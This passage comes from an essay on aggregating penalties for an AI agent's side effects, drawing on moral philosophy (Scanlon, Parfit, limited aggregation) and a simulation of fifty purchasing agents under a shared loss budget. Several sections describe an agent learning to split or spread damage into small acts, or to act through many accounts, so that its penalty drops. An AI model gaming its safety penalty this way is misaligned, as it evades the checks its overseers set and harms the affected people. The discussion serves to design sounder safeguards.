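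Smith and colleagues designed their functions for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3, but reaching the goal in Sokoban or Doors earned 50. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, still lists the right scale for each objective and the choice of zero point as open problems.

Changing the zero point can also change which route the agent takes. Suppose the designer of the Doors world removes the 50 points for reaching the goal, which the agent would earn on either route. The task score falls from 44 to −6 if the agent leaves the doors open, and from 42 to −8 if it closes them. The plain sum is still one point higher with the doors open. With the 50 points included, an agent using SFELLA closed the doors, but without them both task scores are on the exponential side of SFELLA's curve. The SFELLA total is now −404 with the doors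 open and −2,980 with them closed, so the agent leaves them open and saves two moves.

Errors in the relative scale of effects distort even a plain sum. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) found that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequal gains to a rubric reward, because the judge separates good from bad answers by a wider margin on some criteria than on others. A convex curve can magnify such errors. If a designer overstates damage to carpets threefold, a sum counts it three times too heavily, and a sum of squares counts it nine times too heavily.

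A curved penalty also depends on how the designer divides damage into items. Suppose an agent floods ten rooms and does 1 unit of damage in each. The sum is 10 whether the designer lists one flood or ten wet rooms, but the sum of squares is 100 if the designer lists one flood and 10 if the designer lists ten rooms. Dividing an effect into m equal parts divides the sum of squares by m, so an agent may be able to lower its penalty by splitting its damage.

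The designer therefore has to decide what counts as one item before choosing the curve. One option is to add up the damage to each person or computer system over a set period and apply the curve to those totals. Ten small intrusions into one company's server would then count as a single larger effect, however the agent divided them up. But the designer still has to decide whether a company with fifty servers is one victim or fifty, and if the curve squares each total, that choice can change the penalty by a factor of fifty.

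## Can many trivial harms outweigh one grave harm?

The sum rule ranks plan A, which has a thousand tiny effects, below plan B, which has one large effect. The maximum rule ranks plan B lower. Moral philosophers have argued about such choices for decades, mostly in cases where someone can help only one of two groups.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a worker called Jones and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and the World Cup match being broadcast has an hour left. His injury will get no worse if they wait. Scanlon concludes that "we should not wait, no matter how many viewers there are" (quoted in Sakamoto, 2025, *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*). He thinks that we must be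 able to justify a choice to each person separately, and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a more extreme choice between one person being tortured for 50 years and 3^^^3 people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. The number is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. He ruled out further consequences, such as car crashes, and preferred the torture. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended the same answer in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026).

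One reader of *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* objected that specks in a trillion eyes are separate events, and that nobody feels them as one large pain. Nobody feels the combined pain of two torture victims either, yet almost everyone thinks that torturing two people is worse than torturing one. The objector still has to explain why only grave harms add up across people.

A summary of Emma Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* gives two ways to deny that many trivial harms can outweigh one grave harm. The first is to say that many small harms never make an outcome worse than one large harm does. The second is to accept that they can, but deny that many small complaints can together cancel our duty to the person with the large complaint.

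### From torture to specks in small steps

The main argument that enough specks are worse than torture is the spectrum argument. It has two premises:

1. For any number of people who suffer some harm, it would be worse if a large enough number suffered a slightly milder harm.
2. If X is worse than Y, and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z. (This is transitivity.)

Applying the first premise repeatedly, starting from one case of torture, gives a series of cases in which more and more people suffer milder and milder harms, until each person gets only a speck of dust. The second premise then implies that the specks are worse than the torture.

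Suppose torture has size 100 and a speck has size 0.01, and each step makes the harm 1% milder and doubles the number of victims. Each step looks easy to accept, since two harms of size 99 are surely worse than one of size 100. After 917 steps, the harm is as mild as a speck, and there are about 10^276 victims. If harms simply add up, only about 10,000 specks are needed to equal the torture. Both numbers are far below 3^^^3, which is so large that the argument would still work if every step multiplied the victims by a million.

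Alastair Norcross used a series of this kind in a 1997 paper on headaches and human lives, and accepted that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He added that we already make such trades, since a lower speed limit would save lives and we reject it largely for convenience. Larry Temkin's version, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), can take place within a single life. It starts with a period of torture, which is less bad than a slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long. Repeating this step eventually leads to an extra mosquito bite now and then over an immensely long life. If "worse than" is transitive, the bites are worse than the torture. Temkin found this so hard to believe that he questioned transitivity instead.

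Critics of the first premise say that it must fail somewhere in the series. A person might recover from a day of torture but not from decades of it, and perhaps no number of recoverable harms can outweigh an unrecoverable one. However, the premise would then have to fail between two harms that differ by 1%, so sparing one person the slightly graver harm would matter more than sparing a billion people the slightly milder one. Calling the boundary vague helps only a little, because the verdict still has to change somewhere along the series.

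A critic can avoid this by letting numbers matter less as they grow. Suppose n harms of size x together count as

x × n / (n + 1)

which never quite reaches x. One harm of size 100 counts as 50, two of size 99 count as 66, and three of size 98 count as 73.5. If we continue with the smallest number of victims that makes each step worse than the last, we reach 936 harms of size 84, which count as 83.91. No number of harms of size 83 can exceed that, so the series stops there. A single harm is still less bad than two slightly milder ones, and the premise fails only for larger groups.

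This view gives almost no weight to later victims, even though they suffer as much as earlier ones. Under the formula, the second victim of a harm of size 100 adds 16.7 to the total and the thousandth adds 0.0001. Whether it is worth helping someone would also depend on how many strangers already have the same problem.

Temkin doubts transitivity because he thinks different things matter in different comparisons. The number of victims may decide between two similar harms, but severity decides between torture and a speck. The usual reply is that somebody with circular preferences could pay for each of a series of swaps and end up with the original option and less money. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, points out that transitivity is much easier to give up for "we ought to choose X over Y" than for "X is better than Y". Even a utilitarian might hire A over B, and B over C, but C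 over A, because losing to A in particular would make C miserable.

A reader of a repost of *Torture vs. Dust Specks* gave another argument that needs neither premise. In a version with five people, they start with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of pain. Giving each person one more unit results in 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Giving the first person five more units instead results in 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both outcomes have the same levels of pain, so anyone who judges an outcome only by how many people suffer how much must call them equally bad. The same argument works with a trillion people, where one unit could be a speck and a trillion units could be torture.

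The argument doesn't work against someone who judges by how much each person loses, as the maximum rule does when effects are measured from a baseline. Under that rule, the penalty is 1 if each person gets one additional unit and 5 if one person gets five. The example also assumes that many people are already close to torture, which makes an extra unit for everyone seem worse than specks in healthy eyes.

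### Claims that count only against similar claims

Many people think that enough serious harms can outweigh one death but that no number of trivial harms can. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports a survey that asked whether preventing a large enough number of cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one young adult's life, and whether preventing a large enough number of mild, day-long headaches could. Of 532 respondents, 63.9% said yes for paraplegia but no for headaches, 31.2% said no to both, and 4.1% said yes to both. The respondents were mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve notes that they were not representative.

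Philosophers call the majority position limited or partial aggregation. Voorhoeve defended a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). In this version, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the largest total of relevant claims.

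If S is the strongest competing claim and r is the required ratio, a claim of strength s counts only if

s ≥ r × S

This differs from a fixed cutoff, which would count a claim in every comparison or in none. If r is 0.1, a claim of strength 1 counts against a competing claim of strength 8 but not against one of strength 50. So a headache can count against a sore throat but not against a death.

The same rule can be applied to an AI agent's side effects. If r is still 0.1 and each effect falls on a different person, the rule favors plan A over plan B, because plan A's effects of size 0.01 are irrelevant to plan B's single effect of size 5. If plan A's thousand effects each had size 1, they would all count, and the rule would favor plan B.

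Voorhoeve sets the ratio by asking what a person may do for himself. Someone may use his own resources to avoid paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, but he may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death, and a headache is not. John Halstead objected that limited aggregationists can always adjust their principles to fit the verdicts they want. Voorhoeve replied that moral theorists normally try to explain confident judgments with deeper principles, and that the idea of sympathizing with each person in turn independently supports the test.

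The rule can also make the choice between two options depend on a third. In one of Tomlin's examples, the rule implies that rescuers should save 100 people from mild impairment rather than ten from severe impairment. If they also have the option of saving someone from death instead, the mild impairments become irrelevant, and they should save the ten. Voorhoeve and Frances Kamm defend this by arguing that letting a person die to prevent mild impairments would disrespect that person, but letting the person die to prevent many severe ones would not.

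### Adding people and combining choices

Tomlin's main objection concerns groups whose members have claims of different strengths. Suppose a death has strength 99.5, a severe impairment 10 and a mild impairment 1.1, with r again at 0.1. A severe impairment is then barely relevant to a death, and a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to a death.

Group A has one dying person, and group B has ten people who face severe impairment. B wins by 100 to 99.5. Now add one person who faces mild impairment to A and a billion such people to B. Suppose a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim in the other group. The person added to A counts, because the strongest claim in B is a severe impairment. The billion people added to B don't count, because the strongest claim in A is a death. A now wins by 100.6 to 100.

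One could instead compare every claim with the strongest claim in either group. Everyone with the same claim then gets the same treatment, but learning that someone in a group is dying can make it less important to save that group. For example, a lifeboat is heading for 100 people who face mild impairment, because their claims total 110, while those of ten people facing severe impairment total 100. The crew then learns that someone in the first group is dying. Compared with death, the mild impairments no longer count, so the first group's total drops to the dying person's 99.5 and the crew should turn the boat around.

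Tomlin also considers and rejects a third version, in which claims of one kind stop counting everywhere if any of them competes with a much stronger claim. This version gives the right answer in both cases. But if one person who faces mild impairment joins the lifeboat's second group, that person's claim competes with the death, so none of the mild impairments count, including the hundred on the other side. On this version, the crew should again turn the boat around.

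Joe Horton has raised a related problem about combining choices, which Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes as a dilemma. Either a losing group can become the winner by gaining fewer and weaker claims than its rival gains, or two losing groups combined can beat the two winning groups combined. Tomlin's case with a billion people becomes an example of the first possibility if the billion face something slightly worse than mild impairment but still too minor to count against a death.

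The same numbers illustrate the second possibility. In one choice, ten severe impairments outweigh a death by 100 to 99.5. In another, ten mild impairments outweigh a severe one by 11 to 10. If the rescuers have to make both choices together, the ten mild impairments no longer count, because they are now weighed against a death. The two groups that lost separately then win by 109.5 to 100. A plain sum would not reverse the result, because the original winners would total 111 and the losers 109.5.

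Hart argues that the dilemma is not fatal. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, attributes it to the principles that connect separate choices over time, which also conflict with common intuitions about personal prerogatives and cyclical preferences. This may be a good defense for people who make occasional rescues, but it is less reassuring for an AI agent, which might make the two choices in one plan or in two, depending on how its software divides the work.

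### An impossibility result

One might hope to keep transitivity and still protect people from large numbers of trivial claims. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, proved that this is very hard. No transitive ranking of outcomes satisfies all of the following conditions:

- Protection: a large enough gain for the worst-off person outweighs a small enough loss for each of the best off, however many there are.
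- Aggregation: in a population of at least one size, large enough gains for everyone else outweigh a small enough loss for one person.
- Weak Pareto: an outcome is better if everyone is better off.
- Pigou–Dalton: moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one does not make things worse, if the total stays the same and the two don't change places.
- Replication invariance: the ranking of two outcomes stays the same if both populations are copied any number of times.

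For example, suppose one poor person has a well-being of 10 and nine rich people have 100 each. Suppose also that, under the aggregation condition, it is an improvement if the poor person loses 1 and each rich person gains 10. Replication invariance then implies that the same change is an improvement for 50 copies of this group, with 50 poor people and 450 rich ones.

In this example, the protection condition allows a gain of 4 for one of the poorest to justify a loss of 1 for every rich person. Pigou–Dalton then allows the poor to share the 4 units equally, so each gains 0.08. These two steps can be repeated.

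| Stage | Each poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 |
| After the first change | 9 | 110 |
| After one round of protection and sharing | 9.08 | 109 |
| After eleven rounds | 9.88 | 99 |

Each row is at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity the last row is at least as good as the first. But everyone is worse off in the last row than in the first, so by weak Pareto the last row is worse.

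Anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction has to drop a condition. Utilitarians drop protection, and supporters of maximin, which ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person, drop aggregation. Fleurbaey and Tungodden showed that anyone who keeps protection and replication invariance must accept maximin, even if a tiny gain for the worst off means a substantial loss for any number of others. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne give a version without Pigou–Dalton that replaces transitivity with a ban on cycles but strengthens the protection condition somewhat.

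They also describe the geometric Gini, a ranking that drops only replication invariance. It gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on, so the worst-off person always has more weight than everyone else combined. A population with levels 5 and 5 scores 15, and one with levels 3 and 10 scores 16. With two copies of each population, the scores are 75 and 66, so the order reverses.

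A designer could apply the same idea to side effects by giving the largest effect a weight of 1, the next ½, the next ¼, and so on. Plans A, B and C from the first example would score 0.02, 5 and 9.9. However many equal small effects there were, together they would count for no more than twice one of them, and plan C would still score worse than plan B. But effects after the first ten or so would hardly matter. If plan C had only nine further harms of size 4.9 instead of 999, it would still score 9.89.

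Sakamoto found another way out by changing what aggregation requires. If gains for some fixed number of people must be able to outweigh one person's small loss, there is a contradiction with protection even without replication invariance. If the gains have to reach a fixed proportion of the population, the two can coexist. One of Sakamoto's rankings combines the total shortfall of people below a poverty line with the average well-being of everyone. Translated into harms, the penalty is

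λ × total harm below the line + (1 − λ) × average harm

Here λ is the weight on the total below the line, not the penalty weight from earlier. With λ at 0.2, losses of 1 for every well-off person together count as 0.8, whether there are a thousand such people or a billion. A loss of 5 for one person below the line counts as slightly more than 1, so the small losses cannot outweigh it.

However, the ranking gives little protection if the others gain a lot. With λ at 0.2 and the poverty line at zero, pushing one person from 0 to −100 counts as an improvement if everyone else gains 100. Sakamoto calls this judgment "morbid" and suggests capping how much gains to well-off people can count.

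### Small risks of grave harm

Anyone who gives grave harms absolute priority has to say how much weight a tiny chance of one should get. Another reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post asked whether people would choose ten years of annoying pain over a 10^-100 chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. If avoiding even the smallest chance of grave harm takes absolute priority, people should choose the ten years, and someone with a headache should not drive to a pharmacy, because the drive could kill somebody.

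Ignoring small risks doesn't solve the problem, because many of them can add up to a large one, as the discussion of the maximum rule showed.

The other option is to give a small risk a correspondingly small weight, so that preventing a headache can justify a one-in-a-million risk of death. Most people accept this when they drive to the pharmacy. But a million such decisions prevent a million headaches and cause about one death, a trade that limited aggregation was supposed to forbid. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) argues from risk that no adequate version of limited aggregation is possible.

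Supporters of limited aggregation also disagree about how to treat risk. Some take an ex ante view, on which each person's claim depends on the risk that person faces, while others take an ex post view, on which it depends on the harms that would actually occur. A similar question about when to take probability into account came up for the maximum rule.

Suppose we can prevent either ten certain deaths or a 1% chance that 10,000 people will die. The second option prevents 100 deaths on average. But on a simple ex ante view with r at 0.1, we should save the ten. Each of the 10,000 has a claim only a hundredth as strong as that of someone facing certain death, which is below r and so doesn't count against the claims of the ten. Francis (2024) argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that we should sometimes prevent the small risk to many people instead, contrary to the most popular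 versions of the ex ante and ex post views.

Francis objects that the ex ante view gives too much priority to people we can identify. If a billion people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, about a thousand of them will die. On a simple ex ante view, we should still save one person who is certain to die rather than protect the billion, because each of the billion has only a weak claim. The ex post view takes the thousand deaths into account, but Francis argues that it fails to respect the separateness of persons. Francis's alternative distinguishes three senses in which a claim can be strong.

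### Which rule each view supports

| Moral view | Rule for side effects | Can enough trivial harms outweigh a grave one? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Sum | Yes |
| Prioritarianism (extra weight for the worse off) | Convex penalty | Yes, but it takes more of them |
| Sufficientarianism (only shortfalls below a set level matter) | Cutoff | Not if the victims stay above the level |
| Maximin | Maximum | No |
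| Leximin | Leximax | No |
| Geometric Gini | Weights that halve from the largest effect down | Not if the grave harm is at least twice as large as each trivial one |
| Limited aggregation | No fixed formula | No, but enough fairly serious harms can |

The matches are approximate. Prioritarians, for example, care how badly off a person ends up, so they would support a convex penalty on effect sizes only if the victims start out equally well off. Most cases in this debate are also about whom to help, while a penalty on side effects concerns harm that the agent causes. Tomlin notes that someone who would prevent enough headaches instead of saving a life can still refuse to kill one person to prevent those headaches. A designer who agrees could use the sum for most effects and forbid some acts outright.

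Limited aggregation can rank harms in a circle, so no formula that gives each list of harms a fixed score can express it. With the strengths from the lifeboat case, 100 mild impairments outweigh ten severe ones, ten severe ones outweigh a death, and a death outweighs 100 mild ones. The first two comparisons require the mild impairments to score higher than the death, but the third requires them to score lower. Leximax never ranks harms in a circle, but if effect sizes can vary continuously, no single score can represent its ranking either. A single score can represent it if there are only finitely many levels of severity, although a sum with fixed weights also needs a limit on the number of effects.

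An agent could still follow Voorhoeve's rule by comparing its available plans directly. But how much a small harm counted against one plan would depend on which other plans the agent had thought of, and adding a third plan could change its choice between two others even if it never carried out the third.

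## Does the rule reward spreading damage thinly?

Suppose an agent does a total harm of X, either all at once or in n equal acts of size X/n. If each act is a separate item on the list of side effects, the aggregation rule determines whether dividing the harm lowers the penalty. The table uses X = 10.

| Rule | Penalty for n equal acts | 1 act | 10 acts | 1,000 acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X | 10 | 10 | 10 |
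| Maximum | X/n | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Squares | X²/n | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Exponentials | n(e^(X/n) − 1) | 22,025 | 17.2 | 10.05 |
| Square roots | √(nX) | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Count of acts above 0.1 | n, then 0 once X/n is 0.1 or less | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The sum is the only rule under which the number of acts makes no difference. Under the maximum rule and the sum of squares, splitting the damage into a thousand acts cuts the penalty to a thousandth. Under square roots, the penalty is lowest when the agent does all its damage in a single act. Under the threshold count, ten acts get ten times the penalty of one, but a hundred or more get no penalty, because no piece is then larger than the threshold.

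Trial-and-error training reinforces whatever scores well, so an agent can learn to do its damage in small pieces without any notion of evading a rule.

Squares and exponentials are both convex, but the penalty shrinks towards zero under squares and never falls below 10 under exponentials, because the two curves have different slopes at zero. Each curve is almost straight for very small pieces, so the penalty for a finely divided harm approaches X times the slope at zero, which is 0 for squares and 1 for exponentials. A designer who likes squares can therefore add a linear term and use x + x². Plan B's single harm of 5 then scores 30 and plan A scores 10.1, so the concentrated harm still gets the higher penalty. Dividing plan B's harm can bring its penalty close to 5 but never below it.

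Acting also takes time, which limits how finely an agent will divide its work. If each act reduces reward by c and the penalty is λ times the sum of squares, an agent that splits total damage X evenly over n acts loses cn + λX²/n. This loss is smallest at n = X√(λ/c). With X = 10, λ = 1 and c = 0.01, the agent does best with 100 acts and loses 2, compared with about 100 for a single act. Software agents lose little reward per act, so this limit is weak for them.

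### Why no curve escapes the problem

The result for squares holds for every convex penalty. Let g(x) be the penalty for one act of size x, with g(0) = 0. Then n × g(X/n), the penalty for n equal acts that total X, never rises as n grows.

A convex curve never goes above the straight line between two of its points. The size X/(n + 1) lies between 0 and X/n, at a fraction n/(n + 1) of the way, so

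g(X/(n + 1)) ≤ n/(n + 1) × g(X/n) + 1/(n + 1) × g(0)

The last term is zero. Multiplying both sides by n + 1 gives

(n + 1) × g(X/(n + 1)) ≤ n × g(X/n)

so n + 1 acts never get a higher penalty than n. Omelchenko (2026), in *Threshold-Safe Shock Absorption in a Compartmental Voter-Flow Model*, uses the same inequality to study how best to divide a fixed load, and also shows that equal pieces do at least as well as unequal ones.

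A designer might hope for some other curve under which splitting makes no difference. Only a straight line will do. Suppose the penalty adds up g(x) over all acts, g never falls as harm grows, and dividing a harm into equal acts never changes the total. Then g(x) must equal x × g(1):

1. Dividing a harm of size m into m acts of size 1 changes nothing, so g(m) = m × g(1).
2. Dividing the same harm into n acts of size m/n changes nothing either, so g(m) = n × g(m/n). Therefore g(m/n) = (m/n) × g(1), which proves the claim for every fraction.
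3. Any other size x lies between two fractions, a and b, which can be as close together as we like. Since g never falls, g(x) lies between a × g(1) and b × g(1). Only x × g(1) fits between every such pair.

Some rules that are not sums of separate penalties also pass the test, such as a budget or the square of the total harm. But if splitting a harm never changes the penalty, then merging all of a plan's acts into one doesn't change it either, so the penalty can depend only on the total harm. Such a rule gives plan A the same penalty as a single harm of size 10.

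A designer who thinks that one harm of 10 is worse than a thousand harms of 0.01 has to accept that an agent can lower its penalty by replacing the single large harm with the thousand small ones. As long as the items are acts, both claims describe the same comparison.

Sometimes the lower penalty is deserved. Thirty pills at once may be dangerous when one a day is safe, because the body recovers between doses. Omelchenko works out how much splitting helps when recovery is incomplete. If a share f of the existing damage heals between one act and the next, the lowest peak an agent can achieve is

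X / (1 + (n − 1) × f)

When an agent does 10 units of harm in ten acts, accumulated damage peaks at 1 unit if it heals completely between acts, 5.3 if a tenth of it heals, and 10 if none does. A deadline further limits how much splitting helps. If damage heals at 10% a day and must never exceed 1 unit, an agent with ten days can do at most 2 units in total, however many acts it uses. Applying the maximum rule to accumulated damage, instead of to each act, therefore rewards splitting only to the extent that the damage heals.

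### Adding up each victim's harm first

Splitting produces the same total harm through more and smaller acts. Spreading divides it among more victims. An agent can do either without the other, as four ways of overcharging customers by $12 show:

| Plan | Square each act's total, then add | Square each victim's total, then add |
|---|---|---|
| One charge of $12 to one customer | 144 | 144 |
| Twelve charges of $1 to the same customer | 12 | 144 |
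| One batch that charges twelve customers $1 each | 144 | 12 |
| Twelve separate charges of $1 to twelve customers | 12 | 12 |

In the middle column, the agent gains by making twelve charges, even if the same customer pays all of them. In the last column, the number of charges has no effect, because the designer adds up everything that happened to each customer before applying the curve, and those totals don't depend on how the agent divided its acts.

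But the agent can still lower the penalty from 144 to 12 by spreading the loss over more people. Whether twelve people losing $1 each is better than one person losing $12 depends on the moral views in the previous section. A utilitarian would use the plain sum and score all four plans 12, while a prioritarian would accept the scores in the last column.

Even a prioritarian should worry about very large numbers of victims. If the agent overcharges a million customers by one cent each, it takes $10,000, but the sum of squares, in dollars, is only 100, less than the 144 for a single overcharge of $12. A threshold of ten cents per customer would give no penalty at all for the million small charges. The linear term helps here too. With x + x² for each customer, the million small charges score 10,100 and the single charge scores 156. The designer could also set a separate limit on the total.

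The method requires the system to recognize the same victim each time. If an agent damages a shared codebase through twenty different accounts, the system may record twenty cases of minor damage instead of one badly damaged project.

### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer used to have one victim and turn the switch on that victim's instrument a thousand times. No victim could feel the difference made by a single turn, but a thousand turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. Every victim ends up in the same pain as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

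Suppose each turn has size 0.1, so that a victim suffers 100 in total. Each penalty below first adds up the harm to each victim, counting either one torturer's acts or everybody's.

| Rule applied to victims' totals | One torturer, old days | One torturer, now | All torturers, old days | All torturers, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
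| Squares | 10,000 | 10 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Count above 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If we judge each torturer separately, every rule except the sum shows a huge improvement where there is none. Adding up the harm each torturer does to each victim doesn't help, because each torturer now contributes only one turn to each victim's total. The designer has to add up what all the torturers do to a victim before applying the curve.

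The sum gives the right answer for a single torturer, but only because the size of an unnoticeable turn is larger than zero. If the designer measures the pain a victim can report, each turn has size zero and no aggregation rule can recover the harm. Parfit concluded that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. For side effects, this means the baseline has to be a world in which none of the torturers presses the button. The two AI systems in Armstrong's example needed a joint baseline for the same reason, because each would have taken over the other's work.

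### Fifty purchasing agents

Companies that run many AI agents can get into a similar position without any agent misbehaving. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a company with fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure per trading day, where exposure is money it cannot recover by canceling or reselling. On average, it recovers 75% of an order's value.

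On an ordinary day, the agents order independently and stay within the limit. Then a supplier's price spike gives them all a reason to buy at once. For 50 of the day's 1,000 time steps, each agent becomes a hundred times as likely to propose an order. The whole fleet makes about 125 proposals in those 50 steps and roughly 24 during the rest of the day.

When only the individual caps applied, every order was allowed, but the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. Its exposure averaged 2.4 times that tolerance, or about $600,000. That is only about $12,000 per agent, so nobody who checked one agent at a time would have noticed a problem.

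| Number of agents | Exposure with individual caps, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | within the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

The last figure is high partly because Mohammadi kept the limit at $250,000 while the fleet grew, so exposure rose in proportion to the number of agents. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would presumably tolerate more exposure. But even if the limit had grown in proportion to the fleet, exposure would still have been about 2.4 times the limit.

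The alternative was a shared budget. Before each order, a program outside the agents' control charges 52% of the order's value to a common account, and refuses the order if the account would go over $250,000. The rate is 52% because an order loses less than that 95% of the time. With this budget, the company never exceeded its limit, and average exposure stayed near 0.48 times the limit for fleets of every size. Orders lose 25% of their value on average but are charged at 52%, so a full account corresponds to an average exposure of 25/52 of the limit.

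Deliberately splitting an order gains nothing against such a budget, because the charge depends on the order's value. When Mohammadi added a $1.5 million transfer in small pieces, the caps let all of it through, while the budget let through $459,000 however small the pieces were.

The budget improved safety but also blocked routine orders. It let through all of them before the spike but only 14% during it, and afterwards it blocked even routine orders until the account was refilled. A shared account also lets one group of agents use up everybody's allowance. When one group did so, another could complete only 48% of its work. Limiting the first group to 60% of the budget raised that to 89%.

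Waiting for losses to appear worked less well. A circuit breaker stopped all purchases once observed losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker detected them instantly, and at 2.2 times when it detected them 50 time steps late. By then, the agents had already placed the orders.

### When one cause affects every order

The shared budget is a sum, so it is only as accurate as the sizes added together. Mohammadi's program set the charge for each order as if the orders were independent. If they are, some orders lose more than expected and others less, and the differences largely cancel.

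A shared trigger can increase the loss on every order at once. The price spike that leads all fifty agents to buy may also make it harder to cancel or resell, because many other buyers are trying to do the same. In one set of runs, the average recovery fell from 75% to 25% during the burst, so each order lost three times as much as usual. The program still charged 52% of each order's value to the account. If the whole account had been used for such orders, it would have covered about $481,000 of them, and about $361,000 would have been lost, well above the limit. The company exceeded its limit in 59% of these runs, although the total charged to the account never exceeded $250,000.

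The error came from the effect sizes, not from adding them. The program had fixed the sizes in advance, but each one depended on what the other agents were doing. Using the correct higher rate during the burst solved the problem only if the program recognized the burst almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps, the company still exceeded its limit in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten it did no better than with no correction.

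Charging too little is also harder to notice than charging too much. When the program charged half the proper rate, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs without warning. When it charged four times the proper rate, the agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, which any manager would notice.

Using the 95th percentile adds another problem, because it ignores any loss with a probability below 5%. An order with a 4% chance of losing everything would get a charge of zero, and so would twenty such orders. If the orders are independent, the chance that at least one of them fails is 56%. Mohammadi mentions a better measure, expected shortfall, which averages over the worst cases and would charge each of these orders 80% of its value.

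All these results come from a simulation in which Mohammadi chose how strongly the agents respond to the same event. To check that assumption, Mohammadi analyzed 38,452 recorded runs of AI agents on two public benchmarks. The agents' outside effects, such as payments and deletions, depended mainly on the task and much less on the individual agent. When agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them caused the same effect. Agents that are built on similar models and read the same information are therefore likely to act together, so independent charges are a poor default for a large fleet.

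### Pig farms below the limit

Regulators have used size limits for decades, and people have adjusted to them. A limit is attractive when a few large operations produce most of an industry's output. *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (Sneeringer and Key, 2010) explains that an agency can then cover most production without the expense of dealing with every small business.

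In 2003, the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its rules on manure for large livestock farms. For farms that raise pigs to market weight, the stricter rules applied above 2,500 animals. *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) compared the agricultural censuses of 2002 and 2007. Before the change, the number of farms varied smoothly with farm size around 2,500 animals. By 2007 there was a sharp break at that size, even though farms in general had been getting larger. The paper estimated that 8% of the farms near the limit had avoided the rules by staying just below it, and up to 23% in some states.

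Few of these farms seem to have shrunk or split up. According to *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), the source of these figures, most of the avoidance came from new farms that started just below the limit. The effect on a river may be much the same either way. Two new farms with 2,400 pigs each produce about as much manure as one with 4,800, but neither has to follow the stricter rules.

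Chen, Lade and colleagues (2024), in *Sized-based Regulation and Environmental Quality*, linked the regulatory records of livestock farms in Iowa to pollution monitors downstream. Downstream of the large, regulated farms, the rules reduced ammonia concentrations by 6 to 9 percentage points and slightly improved oxygen levels, but did not reduce phosphorus. Downstream of the mid-sized farms, which were exempt, pollution increased. Chen and colleagues estimated that the rules had little discernible effect on water quality overall, because mid-sized farms had become more numerous relative to large ones.

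The rules may not have caused all of the growth in mid-sized farms. Still, anyone who had checked only the regulated farms would have called the policy a success. An AI developer who trains an agent to avoid effects above a threshold, and then measures only those effects, could make the same mistake.

### Assessing projects one at a time

The splitting problem arises in environmental impact assessment because a developer can often present one large scheme as several small ones. A road assessed in five sections may pass all five assessments even if it would fail as a whole.

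One remedy is to assess cumulative effects, which are a project's effects combined with those of other projects on the same river, forest or town. This amounts to adding up each victim's harm first. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to study how their major actions would affect the environment, though they need not choose the least harmful option. For many years, the act's regulations covered impacts from "individually minor but collectively significant actions," a phrase Lewis & Clark Law School quotes in a comment on changes to the rules. The official handbook *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA* cited growing evidence that the most devastating damage may come from many minor effects combined.

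Such assessments take time, and an agency may know little about other people's projects. In 2020, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality dropped the requirement after an executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens and delays (Woolverton 2021, *Turning a Blind Eye to the Environment*). The council later restored it, but in January 2026 finally rescinded all its NEPA regulations, according to the *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* of Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP).

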